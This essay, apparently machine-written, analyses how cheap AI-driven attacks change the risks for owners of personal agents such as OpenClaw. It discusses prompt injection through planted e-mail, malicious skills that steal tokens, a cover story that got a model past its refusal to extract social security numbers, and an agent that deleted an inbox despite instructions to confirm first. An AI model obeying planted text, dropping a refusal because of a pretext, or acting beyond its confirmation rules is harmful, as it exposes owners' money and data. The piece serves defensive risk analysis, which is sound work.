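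*Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) describes a program, reported by Google in November, that read software updates to see which flaws they fixed, then wrote attacks on computers that hadn't installed them. Google didn't say how many of these attacks succeeded. Its chief analyst, John Hultquist, said that attackers mostly still go after known, unfixed flaws, but faster and on a larger scale. This raises the risk for people who run OpenClaw on their own computers and update it late.

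Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists hijacking OpenClaw through prompt injection among the opportunistic attacks that criminals now speed up with AI. One French-speaking criminal in the report downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for keys that the developers had left in the code. A search that large includes unpopular apps too. Anthropic concludes that an unusual set-up no longer protects a system, because AI can quickly make sense of it.

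But most of this evidence is about finding weak systems and stolen keys, with little about studying people. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). The most common use was making tools such as malware, which 67.3% of the accounts did. A criminal who asks a model to summarise a stolen mailbox is harder to spot than one who asks it to write malware, so tailoring may be more common than the bans suggest.

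Malware that adapts to its victim already exists. PromptSpy, a malicious program for Android phones, sends a description of the screen to Google's Gemini model and taps where the model's reply indicates. Its operators can give it a new goal without rewriting it. This is much like the bank experiment of 2025, but on a phone. Google Threat Intelligence Group thinks the operators designed it for a wide range of tasks, though Google had found no apps containing it in Google's official app store.

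### One retired woman's accounts

A post on the blog withblue.ink describes what a tailored attack on an ordinary person might look like. In spring 2026, an attacker got into the e-mail account of the author's retired mother-in-law, who had reused a password exposed in an old data breach. Within a day or so, the attacker had reached more than a dozen of her accounts. They ordered goods from a collectors' marketplace and Walmart, took more than 100,000 frequent-flyer miles, and posted spam on a neighbourhood network. They also changed her security questions to make recovery harder. She and her family spent more than 20 hours over about a week putting things right.

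The author believes an AI agent did this, and argues that in the past a criminal would have looked at a retired woman's mailbox and moved on, because trying a dozen websites by hand would have cost more than it was likely to bring in. If software explores every account at almost no cost, the criminal no longer has to decide whether she is worth the trouble.

The post doesn't establish that any AI was involved. One person could work through a dozen accounts in a day, and several buyers could have used the same stolen login at once. The attacker also sent her a standard blackmail message, claiming to have installed software on her computer and taken compromising photographs, but she doesn't own a computer. A capable model that had read her mail should have written something more believable, so at least that part of the attack wasn't tailored to her. The case is better evidence that attackers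 can profit in many small ways from a victim of modest means than that they have begun using AI agents to do it.

### What still limits attackers

AI companies try to stop criminals from using their models. Anthropic disrupted every operation described in its September report. It found no malicious cyber activity on its strongest models, Claude Fable and Mythos, and the criminals had used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Better safeguards on the stronger models may explain this, but sorting mail and writing letters don't require the strongest model.

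Filters are also poorly suited to stopping this kind of work, because many of the requests look innocent, like the everyday task of summarising a user's correspondence. In one experiment, Carlini and colleagues asked a model to find social security numbers in 83,741 pages of scanned government files. The model refused until they gave it a cover story, and then it refused on only 1,067 images.

A criminal can avoid such filters by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. Zhuo and colleagues point out that attackers can cheaply retrain such a model to remove its refusals. In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, Rescorla (2026) puts the best Chinese models, which include the best open ones, roughly six months to a year behind the leading closed models. The models in the Enron experiments were already available in early 2025,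 so the best open models of late 2026 should be able to do the same work. Blocking a criminal's account therefore adds some cost and delay but doesn't keep tailoring expensive.

Competition will probably have a larger effect on profits. Once tailoring costs every attacker $2, the advantage that Herley's tailored attacker had over the mass attacker disappears. If ten criminals get into the same accounts and share what is there, each needs an average of $400 per victim to break even. The account owners lose the same amount whoever gets it.

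Defenders have the same tools. Google uses AI to find and repair software flaws, and in the phishing trial a Claude model caught nearly all the phishing e-mails it examined. Criminals' automated tools also leave traces that security staff can recognise, and some of the attacks they write don't work, as Matthews reports. But attackers can also automate their response to a defence. Anthropic describes a group of Russian spies whose AI agents checked whether security products had detected their malware, and rebuilt it until it went undetected. Rescorla thinks AI currently favours attackers and may do so for some time.

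Turning access into money is the hardest limit to remove, because a language model can fill in a transfer form but can't replace a money mule. The $40 break-even value is the amount the attacker keeps, so a thief who keeps a fifth of a bank balance on average, as assumed above, needs victims with more than $200 in the account to profit.

Mules also limit the number of victims. The attacker who spends $2 per target gets 125 victims, but mules who can handle five transfers a week would need 25 weeks to empty all the victims' bank accounts, and many owners would notice the break-in long before then. The attacker would do best to start with the fullest accounts. Cheap tailoring could therefore let criminals examine everyone and still rob mainly the better-off, as long as they are stealing from bank accounts.

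Lower attack costs threaten ordinary owners most through crimes that don't need money mules, such as cryptocurrency theft, blackmail paid in cryptocurrency, and theft of AI access. According to Matthews, Google has seen thieves run up more than $100,000 in AI charges on a victim's cloud account in one day.

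## Does keeping a low profile protect anyone?

*The coming AI personal security nightmare*, a blog essay, expresses the fear that a low profile will stop protecting people once AI agents can do an expert attacker's work and cost little enough to run against individuals. The essay gives the usual advice for people who aren't famous: install updates, avoid suspicious links, and accept that an expert who chose to attack you would succeed, but "be glad you're not that important". Many careful people likewise assume that no skilled attacker would bother with them.

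In Herley's model, a low profile helps protect people, but only when attacks cost something and the prize is limited. Criminals are few, tailored attacks take effort, and most people worth robbing escape because attackers can't identify them. But the need to make a profit would not stop an attacker from trying everyone if attacks cost nothing, or from trying one person until something worked if the prize were unlimited.

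People use "low profile" to mean four different things. It can describe someone who isn't known to have money, whose contact details aren't in circulation, whose computer can't be reached from the internet, or who uses software that few others use. Any of these can be true without the others, and each protects against different attacks.

### Who receives phishing e-mails

In *Who is targeted by email-based phishing and malware?* (2020), Simoiu, Zand and colleagues analysed 1.2 billion messages that Gmail's filters had flagged as phishing or malware between April and August 2020. On average, 17 million users received at least one each week, fewer than 2% of Gmail's more than one billion users.

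The researchers compared these users with a sample of users who had received no such messages. For each trait, they calculated an odds ratio, which is the odds of being targeted for people with the trait divided by the odds for people without it, holding the other traits constant.

| Trait | Compared with | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Details exposed in another company's data breach | Not exposed | 5.20 |
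| Very active Gmail user | Inactive user | 5.18 |
| Lives in the Democratic Republic of Congo | United States | 2.64 |
| Has set up a recovery phone or e-mail address | Has not | 2.34 |
| Lives in Australia | United States | 2.20 |
| Aged 55 to 64 | Aged 18 to 24 | 1.64 |
| Aged 65 or over | Aged 18 to 24 | 1.50 |
| Uses two-factor login | Password only | 1.34 |
| Uses Gmail only on a phone | Several types of device | 0.80 |

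The two largest ratios concern how easily an attacker could find the address. There is little sign that attackers sought out wealthy people. Congo, one of the world's poorest countries, ranks above the United States, although the country ratios swung so much from week to week that their order means little. People who use only a phone, who may be poorer on average, faced slightly lower odds. Older people faced higher odds, either because attackers think they are easier to deceive or because their addresses have had longer to spread.

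Some of these traits can't be what attracted the attackers. An outsider can't see whether a Gmail account has a recovery phone number, yet people who had set up a recovery method had more than twice the odds of being targeted. They probably have older, busier accounts and have given their address to more websites, which may also explain part of the 5.20 odds ratio for data breaches. However, the breach ratio was higher in weeks dominated by phishing than in weeks dominated by malware, and Simoiu and colleagues suggest that phishers in particular use leaked data.

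An older study shows how little some attackers know about their targets. At a large British internet provider, the share of spam in people's mail varied with the first letter of their address, which makes sense if spammers guess addresses from lists of common names.

Keeping an address out of breaches may therefore reduce the attacks on it, perhaps by as much as a factor of five, but would not stop them. If attackers targeted 1% of unexposed users each week, they would target about 5% of exposed users. An unexposed user would then be targeted in about one week every two years, and an exposed user in two or three weeks a year. If an agent reads all incoming mail, each message that gets past the filter is another chance to hijack it.

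The study is much weaker evidence about tailored attacks. It counts only phishing messages with a link that Google had identified as malicious, so it leaves out personal letters that ask for a reply. It also measures whom attackers targeted, not who lost money, and it covers the first months of the pandemic, when phishing was unusually common.

### Contact details that are already out

Few people can still choose to keep their details private. The collection of leaked logins that Simoiu and colleagues used already held more than four billion entries in 2020, and companies have kept losing data since. In January 2026 an intruder tricked their way into Betterment, an automated investment service, and exposed 1.4 million e-mail addresses, with names and locations, according to Have I Been Pwned's *Betterment Data Breach*. Some records included birth dates, phone numbers and home addresses. Customers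 then received messages promising high returns if they sent cryptocurrency to a certain wallet.

Everyone on the list had money to invest and was used to hearing from Betterment, so the thieves could use one message for all of them without knowing anything about individual customers. A leaked list can give a mass attack some of the advantages of a tailored one.

Caution can even put people on such a list. Ledger sells hardware wallets, small devices that keep the keys to a person's cryptocurrency off the internet. After thieves stole its customer data in 2020, criminals sent ransom e-mails that used the leaked addresses to threaten home invasions, and Ledger took down 171 phishing sites in two months, as CryptoSlate's *Ledger customer data breached* recounts. In January 2026 customers' names and contact details leaked again, this time from Global-e, which handles orders for Ledger's online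 shop (SiliconANGLE's *Ledger confirms leak of customer data from third-party Global-e hack* (2026)). The devices were not at fault in either case, but the leaked purchase data identified buyers as likely cryptocurrency owners even if they had told no stranger about their coins.

### When a list shows who has money

Keeping their wealth private protects people against attackers who have to spend real effort on each victim. In the earlier illustration, the tailored attacker spent $150 per target and broke even only if one target in ten had $30,000 in coins. A web search is unlikely to identify such holders that reliably, but a leaked list can.

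Criminals have paid for lists like that. They recruited overseas customer-service workers to copy the records of more than 69,000 customers of Coinbase, a large crypto exchange, then posed as Coinbase staff and persuaded customers to transfer their coins (Fortune (2025)). Coinbase estimated the cost of the breach at $180 million to $400 million, or $2,600 to $5,800 for each customer on the list. By comparison, the Russian market for stolen browser profiles took in $5.50 to $7.30 per victim. The Coinbase figure overstates what the thieves made, since it includes the company's own expenses and many customers on the list lost nothing. But even if the thieves kept only a tenth of the lower estimate, they would have made about $260 per name.

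Tax files would be even more useful, because they state what a person owns. In 2024 a French tax official allegedly stole and sold files on wealthy crypto owners, with their names, home addresses, phone numbers and holdings. The analysis company Chainalysis thinks this is the most likely cause of a wave of violent robberies in France, in which robbers invade homes or kidnap people to force a transfer of coins, according to The Block's *More than $30 million stolen in violent crypto attacks in 2026* (2026). These attacks rose from about 1.9 a month in 2025 to 4.6 a month in the first half of 2026. Worldwide, violent thieves took more than $30 million in those six months.

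The connection with the tax files is plausible but unproven. Robbers who knew what each victim owned should succeed more often, yet the share of attempts worldwide that ended in a payment fell from 67% in 2024 to 49% in 2025 and 26% by late June 2026. Chainalysis attributes the fall to more numerous and less selective attackers in France. Attacks there became more frequent after January 2026, when the authorities made the tax case public and Waltio, a crypto tax service, disclosed a breach affecting some 50,000 users. The publicity may have attracted robbers who had never seen a file. Chainalysis also treats the 93% share of local residents among French victims as a sign of planning, but most people in France on any given day live there, so unplanned attacks would also hit mostly residents.

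A leak also endangers people who own no crypto. Infosecurity Magazine's *Violent Physical Crypto Thefts Surge to $30m in Losses* (2026) reports that more than 40% of the attacks in France in the first half of 2026 targeted a relative of the crypto owner.

Home invasion is expensive and dangerous for robbers, so they almost always target people they believe to be rich, and they usually need some information to form that belief. Crypto owners are therefore well protected if nobody knows that they own crypto. But a single leak from a shop, an exchange or a tax office can end that protection, and owners can't prevent such a leak or be sure of learning about it.

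### Machines that strangers can find

A criminal could find OpenClaw installations by scanning the internet. In *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, Cruz imagines an incautious owner thinking, "Who's going to find my AI assistant anyway?" Cruz works for Bitsight, a company that scans the internet to measure security risks. Its scanner checked every public internet address for OpenClaw once a day, each time within a few hours, and found more than 30,000 different installations between 27 January and 8 February 2026.

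Researchers measure how quickly strangers arrive by setting up honeypots, decoy machines that look vulnerable and record every visit. A University of Dhaka honeypot imitating a server that accepts remote logins drew its first attack within an hour and 63,247 hits from 4,262 addresses in 12 days (APNIC's *What we learned from 63,000 attacks in 12 days* (2026)). In an earlier experiment with 320 decoys, intruders broke into 80% within 24 hours and all of them within a week, according to Redmond Channel Partner (2021). The delay varied by program, according to Unit 42's *Cloud Cybersecurity Research*, which describes the same experiment. None of these decoys belonged to anyone in particular, so the visitors can't have chosen them for their owners.

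Visitors also look for AI software. In *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) set up four decoys imitating Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own computer that requires no password by default. The decoys, on a commercial cloud service and a university network, recorded 290,887 interactions from 2,793 addresses in 84 days this summer. Most visitors were programs that requested a list of the machine's models, and the typical address sent two or three requests. Some visitors tried to install cryptocurrency-mining software or use up the machine's capacity.

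About 65% of the addresses contacted only one of the four Ollama decoys, and 8% contacted all four. With almost 2,800 addresses searching, strangers still found every decoy. Cruz quotes an account of a decoy imitating OpenClaw that received its first probes within minutes. The more sophisticated visitors ignored the language model and tried commands from OpenClaw's code, so they had evidently studied the program.

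There may have been little scanning for AI tools at first. Bruneau (2026), in *Scanning for AI Models*, found that a network of volunteer sensors began recording requests for OpenClaw, Claude and other AI tools on 10 March, apparently all from one address. But if a control panel has no password, its owner can lose everything stored in it to a single visitor.

Most visits do no harm. OffSeq's *Mirage field report*, which covers five decoys that recorded more than seven million events a week in summer 2026, found that almost none of this traffic was real exploitation. At the University of Dhaka, only 14 of the hits led to an attempt to download malware. Counts of "attacks" on decoys therefore exaggerate the danger to a machine with good passwords, though they show that strangers will test those passwords. OpenClaw did not require a good password, and Cruz found that it accepted the single letter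 "a".

Obscurity gives almost no protection to a machine that scanners can reach over the internet. A machine that doesn't answer outsiders at all is completely protected from this kind of search. OpenClaw has settings that limit it to its own computer or to a private network, but they don't protect against a planted e-mail, because the agent fetches the e-mail itself.

### Software that few others use

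Unusual software attracts fewer strangers. *Measuring Healthcare Data Leaks and Security Flaws at Internet Scale* (2026) describes a decoy that answered requests in the formats hospitals use for scans and patient records. Over nine months, strangers looking for X-ray images and similar files scanned it between 4 and 22 times a day, whereas the Dhaka decoy averaged about 5,270 hits a day. The two studies counted different things, but that can't explain all of a gap of more than 200 times. Still, the hospital decoy had visitors every day, although its address didn't suggest a hospital.

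Whether an attacker goes further than a visit depends on whether the software's users are together worth more than it costs to find a flaw and build the attack. If each agent brought in two cents, as in the hypothetical mass attack, a flaw that reached all ten million Muse accounts would be worth $200,000, and one in an agent with 10,000 users would be worth $200. An attack that cost $5,000 to prepare would not be worth aiming at the smaller product.

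A low profile protects users less when attackers can search for flaws cheaply. If an attacker earned two cents per user, an agent with 4,500 users would cover the $90 in computing costs that a language model needed to find each serious flaw in little-used browser extensions. An unusual agent may also have more in common with other agents than it seems, because many run on the same few companies' models, and text that hijacks a model in one product may work in another.

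Popularity can make a product a more attractive target. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) makes this argument mathematically for financial firms whose agents share one underlying model. The shared model becomes an attractive target when the attacker's prize grows with the number of agents but the cost of the attack does not. Running more copies doesn't make the firms safer, because the same fault affects them all. In this analysis, better detection can also push attackers towards irreversible harm, which for a personal agent would include cryptocurrency transfers. The figures are illustrative, so the paper explains why a shared platform might attract attackers but doesn't measure how often it does.

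This summer, a costly exploit hit Coldcard, a specialist hardware wallet for Bitcoin with careful users. A mistake in its March 2021 software made some devices choose their secret keys less randomly than they should have. The oldest devices chose from as few as 2<sup>40</sup> possible keys, or about 1.1 trillion, instead of 2<sup>128</sup>, which is far too many to try, according to TRM Labs' *The Largest Hardware Wallet Exploit of 2026* (2026). A computer trying a million keys a second would get through 1.1 trillion in 13 days. Attackers could generate possible recovery phrases on their own machines and check which ones opened real wallets (Fortune, 2026).

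From 30 July, thieves took about $116 million from more than 5,200 Bitcoin addresses without needing to contact the owners, touch their devices or learn their names. One victim lost about $1.6 million despite keeping the device in a safe-deposit box and never connecting it to the internet (TechSpot). The device also ran software that few people use, which did not protect the owner either.

The thieves also worked their way down to smaller wallets. The first sweep took about $38 million from some 500 wallets, an average of $76,000. The third averaged 0.1 bitcoin per victim, or roughly $6,500, according to Cobo's *Coldcard Hardware Wallet Attack Exceeds $88 Million in Losses* (2026). Bitcoin balances are public, though the owners' names are not, so the thieves could see which wallets held the most. Once they had the method, robbing a small wallet took almost no extra effort, and having a smaller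 balance delayed the theft by only a few days.

Obscurity had some value before that, because the flaw went unnoticed for five years. Popularity attracts honest researchers as well as thieves. Between 31 January and 15 April 2026, people filed 470 security advisories (notices of flaws) against OpenClaw, more than six a day, according to *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026). That number is alarming, but owners can install fixes for reported flaws. An agent with few users might have as many flaws that nobody has reported.

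Large platforms can also afford better protection, which makes them more expensive to attack. In the crypto trade, this may have driven thieves towards individuals. *Crypto criminals now pay 14x higher fees to evade detection, Chainalysis reports* (CryptoSlate, 2025) says that thefts from personal wallets made up 23.35% of the money stolen by mid-2025, and that Chainalysis linked their growing share partly to better security at exchanges. But more than three-quarters of the stolen money still came from elsewhere, so strong platforms remained worth attacking. A hosted agent's owner probably faces fewer successful attacks than someone who runs OpenClaw carelessly, but when an attack on the platform does succeed, the owner can't separate themselves from its millions of other users.

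### Governments that spy on people

The difficulty of turning access into cash protects many people from thieves but not from spies, because someone who wants to read a celebrity's messages has succeeded once they get in.

Simoiu and colleagues list journalists, politicians and activists among the people at heightened risk, and mention that Google and Microsoft offer special protection for such people's accounts. The price of government spyware kept most other people safe from it. The New York Times reported in 2016 that NSO Group, an Israeli company, charged governments $650,000 to spy on ten iPhones, plus a $500,000 set-up fee. No thief would pay $65,000 per phone to rob an ordinary person, and no government would pay it to read the messages of someone it had never heard of. Known groups of victims are often small. In January 2025, WhatsApp said it had warned about 90 people, including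 journalists, that spyware from another company, Paragon, had targeted them.

A low profile protects an unknown person very well when an attack costs that much. It does little for a reporter whose name appears on every article. The government already knows whom it wants, and it can often get a phone number from the phone company without needing a data breach. Using an unusual agent might delay the spies, but a state, unlike a thief, can afford to study one product for one victim.

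Agents could make more people worth spying on. A planted e-mail costs far less than phone spyware, and a language model can read a stolen mailbox for a few dollars. A government that once watched only a reporter might then also watch the reporter's sources, relatives and colleagues, most of whom have relied on a low profile for protection. This is an inference from the costs, as none of the published cases of hijacked personal agents involves government spying.

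### Partners with access to the device

The essay that began this section quotes a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides attackers into Mossad, the Israeli intelligence agency, and not-Mossad. Mickens says a good password and some care with e-mail are probably enough against the second group. An abusive partner fits neither group, because they have no special skills or budget but may know the password and can pick up the phone while it's unlocked.

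None of the four kinds of low profile helps against a partner, who knows what money there is and has every contact detail. A partner sitting at the computer doesn't need to reach it over the internet, and can open an unusual program as easily as a popular one.

Controlling partners have often needed to install stalkerware, an app that secretly reports what someone does on their phone. Kaspersky counted 31,031 of its users affected by it in 2023, which must be a small part of the total because most phones don't run Kaspersky's software. An agent could make such an app unnecessary. People can write to the agent Muse in WhatsApp, so anyone who can unlock the owner's phone could ask it where the owner is going this week or whom they have been writing to. Nothing obvious would mark the question as an attack, and the phone would contain no malware for a scanner to find.

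Secrecy does matter after a separation. Someone who has left a partner can protect themselves with a new address, new accounts and an agent that the former partner has never seen or logged in to. They need to hide from one person who knows them well, and being unknown to criminals doesn't help with that.

### What obscurity is worth at different costs

For attacks that are about money, a simple calculation shows how much being unknown can help. Take the case in which one owner in 10,000 has $30,000 in coins that an intruder could move, and one tailored attempt in 20 succeeds. To an attacker who knows nothing about the owners, an attempt on any one of them is worth

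1/10,000 × 1/20 × $30,000 = $0.15

On a leaked list where one person in ten has the money, an attempt is worth

1/10 × 1/20 × $30,000 = $150

An attacker who spends between 15 cents and $150 per target will therefore attack people on the list and leave everyone else alone. At $2, the earlier guess for an attack by a language model, a low profile would still protect the one owner in 10,000 with a valuable wallet. That protection would end only if the cost fell below 15 cents.

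Ordinary wealth is harder to hide, because an attacker can assume that many people have it. Suppose half of all agent owners have a bank account from which a thief could keep $440, the earlier figure for a $2,200 balance. An attempt on a random owner is then worth $11 on average and costs $2, so the attacker doesn't need a list of who has money. Until the thief runs out of mules, a low profile protects someone with a modest bank account less than someone with a secret fortune.

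The table applies this to each kind of attack. The costs are rough, and several come from the earlier illustrations.

| Attack | Cost of one more target | What a low profile does |
|---|---|---|
| Mass e-mail, including planted text | Less than a hundredth of a cent through a hired service | Hiding wealth does nothing; an address outside the breaches draws fewer messages |
| Malicious skills and infostealers | Almost nothing | Nothing for anyone who installs one; rare software may not be on the malware's list |
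| Searches for open machines | Almost nothing | Nothing if the machine answers strangers; complete protection if it doesn't |
| A flaw in a shared platform | Almost nothing | Hiding wealth does nothing; a rare product is safer only while its flaws cost more to find than its users are worth |
| Tailored fraud or theft | $150 by hand, perhaps $2 with a language model | Strong protection for hidden fortunes until a list leaks; weak protection for ordinary bank accounts once attacks cost $2 |
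| Violent robbery | High, with a risk of prison | Strong protection until a list leaks |
| Government spyware | About $65,000 per phone in 2016 | Strong protection for people the government has no interest in; almost none for those it has chosen |
| Abuse by a partner | Almost nothing | Nothing, except for accounts and devices the partner doesn't know about |

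## What makes a user a less profitable target?

An owner who can't rely on obscurity can still be worth less to an attacker. For one agent owner, an attacker's expected return is

return = reach × yield × value kept − cost

Reach is the chance that the attack gets to the owner's agent, and yield is the chance that it then works. Value kept is what remains after banks and money mules have reduced the amount stolen, and cost is what the attacker spends on that owner. Halving reach, yield or value kept halves the attacker's income from that owner.

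A careful owner loses less if a mass attack succeeds, but one owner's caution doesn't deter the attacker, who works from averages and never learns who was careful. Caution also helps when attackers make hijacked agents report what they can access, because an agent with a $50 allowance isn't worth pursuing further.

### Keeping strangers' text and skills out

Keeping the agent out of the inbox would cut attackers' reach the most, since anyone can write to an e-mail address. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software practitioners who use AI agents at work, and 58.9% said they would never give one access to e-mail or other personal information. Muse's owners often give it that access, and an assistant that can't read e-mail is much less useful. A compromise is to give the agent its own address and forward only what it needs. Forwarded messages can still contain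 planted text, though, and the agent won't notice a bill that the owner forgot to forward.

Skills are easier to give up. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Erichsen and colleagues) analysed 67,453 skills listed on ClawHub on 31 May 2026. The catalogue's automatic review had judged 206 of them, or 0.3%, malicious. Someone who installed ten skills at random would have had about a 3% chance of getting at least one of those.

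Catalogues delete malicious skills after researchers report them. The current version of *Do Not Mention This to the User* reports that catalogues have removed all 157 skills that Liu and colleagues reported, up from 93.6% in an earlier version. Some people may have installed those skills before they were removed. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also saw attackers republish the same skill under new names and accounts, so a deletion sets them back little. *MalSkills* (2026) reports 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills in three catalogues that already ran security checks.

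ClawHub checks the skills in its catalogue with three detectors. VirusTotal looks for known malware and flagged 7.75% of the skills. A second program looks for dangerous patterns in the code and text and flagged 6.57%. SkillSpector, made by Nvidia, judges what the instructions would let an agent do and flagged 48.7%. All three detectors flagged only 468 of the same skills, or 0.69% of the catalogue, and 81.9% of the flagged skills were flagged by only one detector.

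The detectors disagree partly because they look for different things. VirusTotal flagged 73% of the 206 malicious skills. SkillSpector flagged 7%, mainly because it had no result for most of the others. All the detectors missed 50 of the 206, which the review judged malicious on other evidence, such as where they came from.

An owner who refused every flagged skill would give up 53% of the catalogue. Refusing only those that VirusTotal flags would give up about 8%, and would reduce the share of malicious skills among the rest from 0.3% to 0.09%. That is a good trade-off, but the reduction overstates how well VirusTotal works, because the review takes its results into account. The review's verdicts also came from a language model, and Koc and colleagues don't treat them as ground truth.

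Stricter scanners can also raise more false alarms. In *MalSkillBench* (2026), scanners caught between 8.7% and 98.4% of malicious skills. The one that caught 98.4% also flagged 937 harmless skills, or about 23% of the harmless skills tested, judging by its other scores. At those rates, it would flag more than 15,000 harmless skills on ClawHub along with about 200 malicious ones, so fewer than one warning in 70 would be correct. Attackers in Herley's analysis have the same problem when victims are rare.

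A skill's name doesn't help users much in judging its safety either. Liu and colleagues found a calculator that gave an attacker control of the computer and an e-mail skill that secretly copied every message to someone else. The surest way to lower this risk is to install fewer skills, though the user then goes without the functions the others would have provided.

### Login checks, and the tokens that avoid them

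Owners can lower an attack's yield by choosing a model that better resists planted text or by making their accounts harder to break into. The best measurements of account protection predate personal agents. Google's *How effective is basic account hygiene at preventing hijacking* (2019) reports a year-long study of the extra identity checks Google requires when a sign-in looks suspicious, for example because it comes from a new device. The table shows the share of attacks that each check blocked.

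| Check | Automated bots | Bulk phishing | Targeted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code sent by text message | 100% | 96% | 76% |
| Prompt on the owner's phone | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Question about the last sign-in location | Effective, no figure given | As low as 10% | Similarly weak |

Text-message codes stopped 96% of bulk phishing attempts but only about 75% of targeted ones, so they reduced the bulk phisher's yield much more. Targeted attackers did better partly because they could trick people into passing on the code. No one who relied only on security keys (small devices used to prove a login) fell for targeted phishing during the study.

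These checks also raise the attacker's cost. Google described criminals who charged about $750 to break into one account and kept trying for more than a month. It estimated that only one user in a million faced such an attack. At that price, almost no user priced at $7 on the Russian market would be worth attacking this way.

Login checks inconvenience account owners. In one of Google's experiments, 38% of users didn't have their phone with them when the check appeared. *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019), the paper behind Google's figures, reports that 52% of legitimate users failed to sign in when challenged, though 97% got in a short time later.

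Someone who hijacks an agent can get around these checks because the agent is already logged in. When an owner connects an e-mail account, they pass the check once, and the e-mail service gives the agent a token, a string of characters that it sends in place of the password with each later request. Google's check appears at a suspicious sign-in, but the hijacker doesn't need to sign in. The hijacker's requests come from the usual program with a valid token, so they don't trigger a check on the owner's phone.

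A thief who copies the token may avoid the check too, unless the service detects that the request comes from an unusual location. Koc and colleagues describe a harmless skill that saves the owner's meeting notes using the login token of an app already on the computer. A malicious skill could do the same, and Liu and colleagues found malicious skills that searched for Anthropic and GitHub tokens.

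Access tokens expire, and owners can disconnect services they seldom use. Someone who gives the agent access to a tax account each April could revoke that access in May with almost no inconvenience. Disconnecting e-mail every evening would be even safer, but then the agent couldn't sort the mail overnight.

### Limits on what a hijacked agent can take

The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises giving agents read-only access where possible, capping their spending, and requiring approval for payments and anything irreversible. An agent that can read a bank statement but not make transfers can still help with a budget, so many people lose little by limiting it to read-only access.

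People who want their agent to make payments can limit their losses by giving it a separate account. Under the earlier assumptions, if the agent can reach only an account holding less than $200, even an attack that costs $2 per target would not recover its cost. A thief would keep about 39% of the value of any stolen coins, so the equivalent limit for a crypto wallet is about $100. Most people would do better not to give the agent access to crypto at all, since few errands require it.

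A spending limit has to cover a whole week or month, because a cap of $50 per purchase would have allowed the $45 running shoes in Unit 42's example and then a second pair. Low caps also interfere with legitimate shopping. Muse's bigger spenders, who average over $200 per purchase, would often exceed a $200 cap.

A spending cap works best if the bank or card company enforces it. If the owner only tells the agent never to spend more than $50, planted text may override that instruction. Summer Yue's agent began deleting her inbox even though it had instructions to confirm before acting. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, described in FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, uses a stronger method. The owner's stated limits and the contents of the basket each get a cryptographic signature, which helps expose a purchase that planted text has altered.

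Spending limits don't protect private data. Someone whose agent has a card with a $100 limit and ten years of e-mail is a poor target for theft but could still be a good one for blackmail. If the product allows it, the owner can reduce that risk by giving the agent access only to recent mail or one folder, but the agent then can't find an old warranty or a forgotten booking.

### Do people read the prompts?

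Many products ask the owner to approve risky actions, which lowers an attacker's yield only if the owner notices a bad one. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which nobody had requested.

People who had to approve every action allowed 40% of those they hadn't requested. A second group, whose model handled safe actions and passed on the rest, allowed 46%. A third group first set their own rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money. They approved 67% of the unrequested actions that reached them. Of their 140 rules, 114 were "ask", so they had mostly postponed the decision.

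People often approved small purchases. Depending on the group, 35% to 61% of those asked approved $12 of travel insurance they hadn't requested, and 32% to 61% approved a $25 airport lounge pass. No real money was at stake, so people may be stricter with their own. The purchases suited the trip, but a thief would also try to make a payment look like part of the owner's plans.

Programmers do no better. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of prompts, most of which are probably harmless. Anthropic also gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and inserted one clearly dangerous command into each session. Only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had less to lose because they weren't working on their own computers, but the decline suggests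 that fatigue also played a part.

People describe their own habits more favorably. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved them by default. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

Many people turn approval prompts off. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with them disabled. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* says users grant agents more freedom as they gain experience. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of them, and prompts that didn't make the consequences clear contributed to 31.

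Prompts also take time. Yan's participants spent about eight seconds on each one when they had to approve everything. At 18 prompts a day, that comes to more than 14 hours a year. An agent that asked only before payments, and made one payment a day, would take about 48 minutes a year. Rarer prompts might also get more attention, since Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual requests.

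An automatic check can replace some of the confirmation prompts. Anthropic's check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to testers. The test covered programming, so the result may not carry over to shopping or e-mail, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result because it sells the product. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) lists user confirmation as one of several defences, alongside filters and training the model to ignore planted text.

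### What many cheap attempts do to a set of defences

Combining several imperfect defences can work well, but cheap attacks weaken the combination. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, a paper for an annual workshop on the economics of information security, gives the chance that at least one attack succeeds as

L = 1 − (1 − p<sup>n</sup>)<sup>N</sup>

Here n is the number of defences, p is the chance that each one fails, and N is the number of attempts. An attempt must beat every defence, which happens with probability p<sup>n</sup>.

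Suppose an owner has three defences: a spam filter, a model that usually ignores planted text, and a confirmation prompt before payments. If each fails independently 10% of the time, one attempt has a one in 1,000 chance of getting past all three. Suppose an attacker believes this owner has $30,000 in cryptocurrency and is willing to spend $1,500 on the attack. That budget covers ten attempts at $150 each, or 750 at $2 each.

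| Attempts | Three defences | Four defences | Five defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
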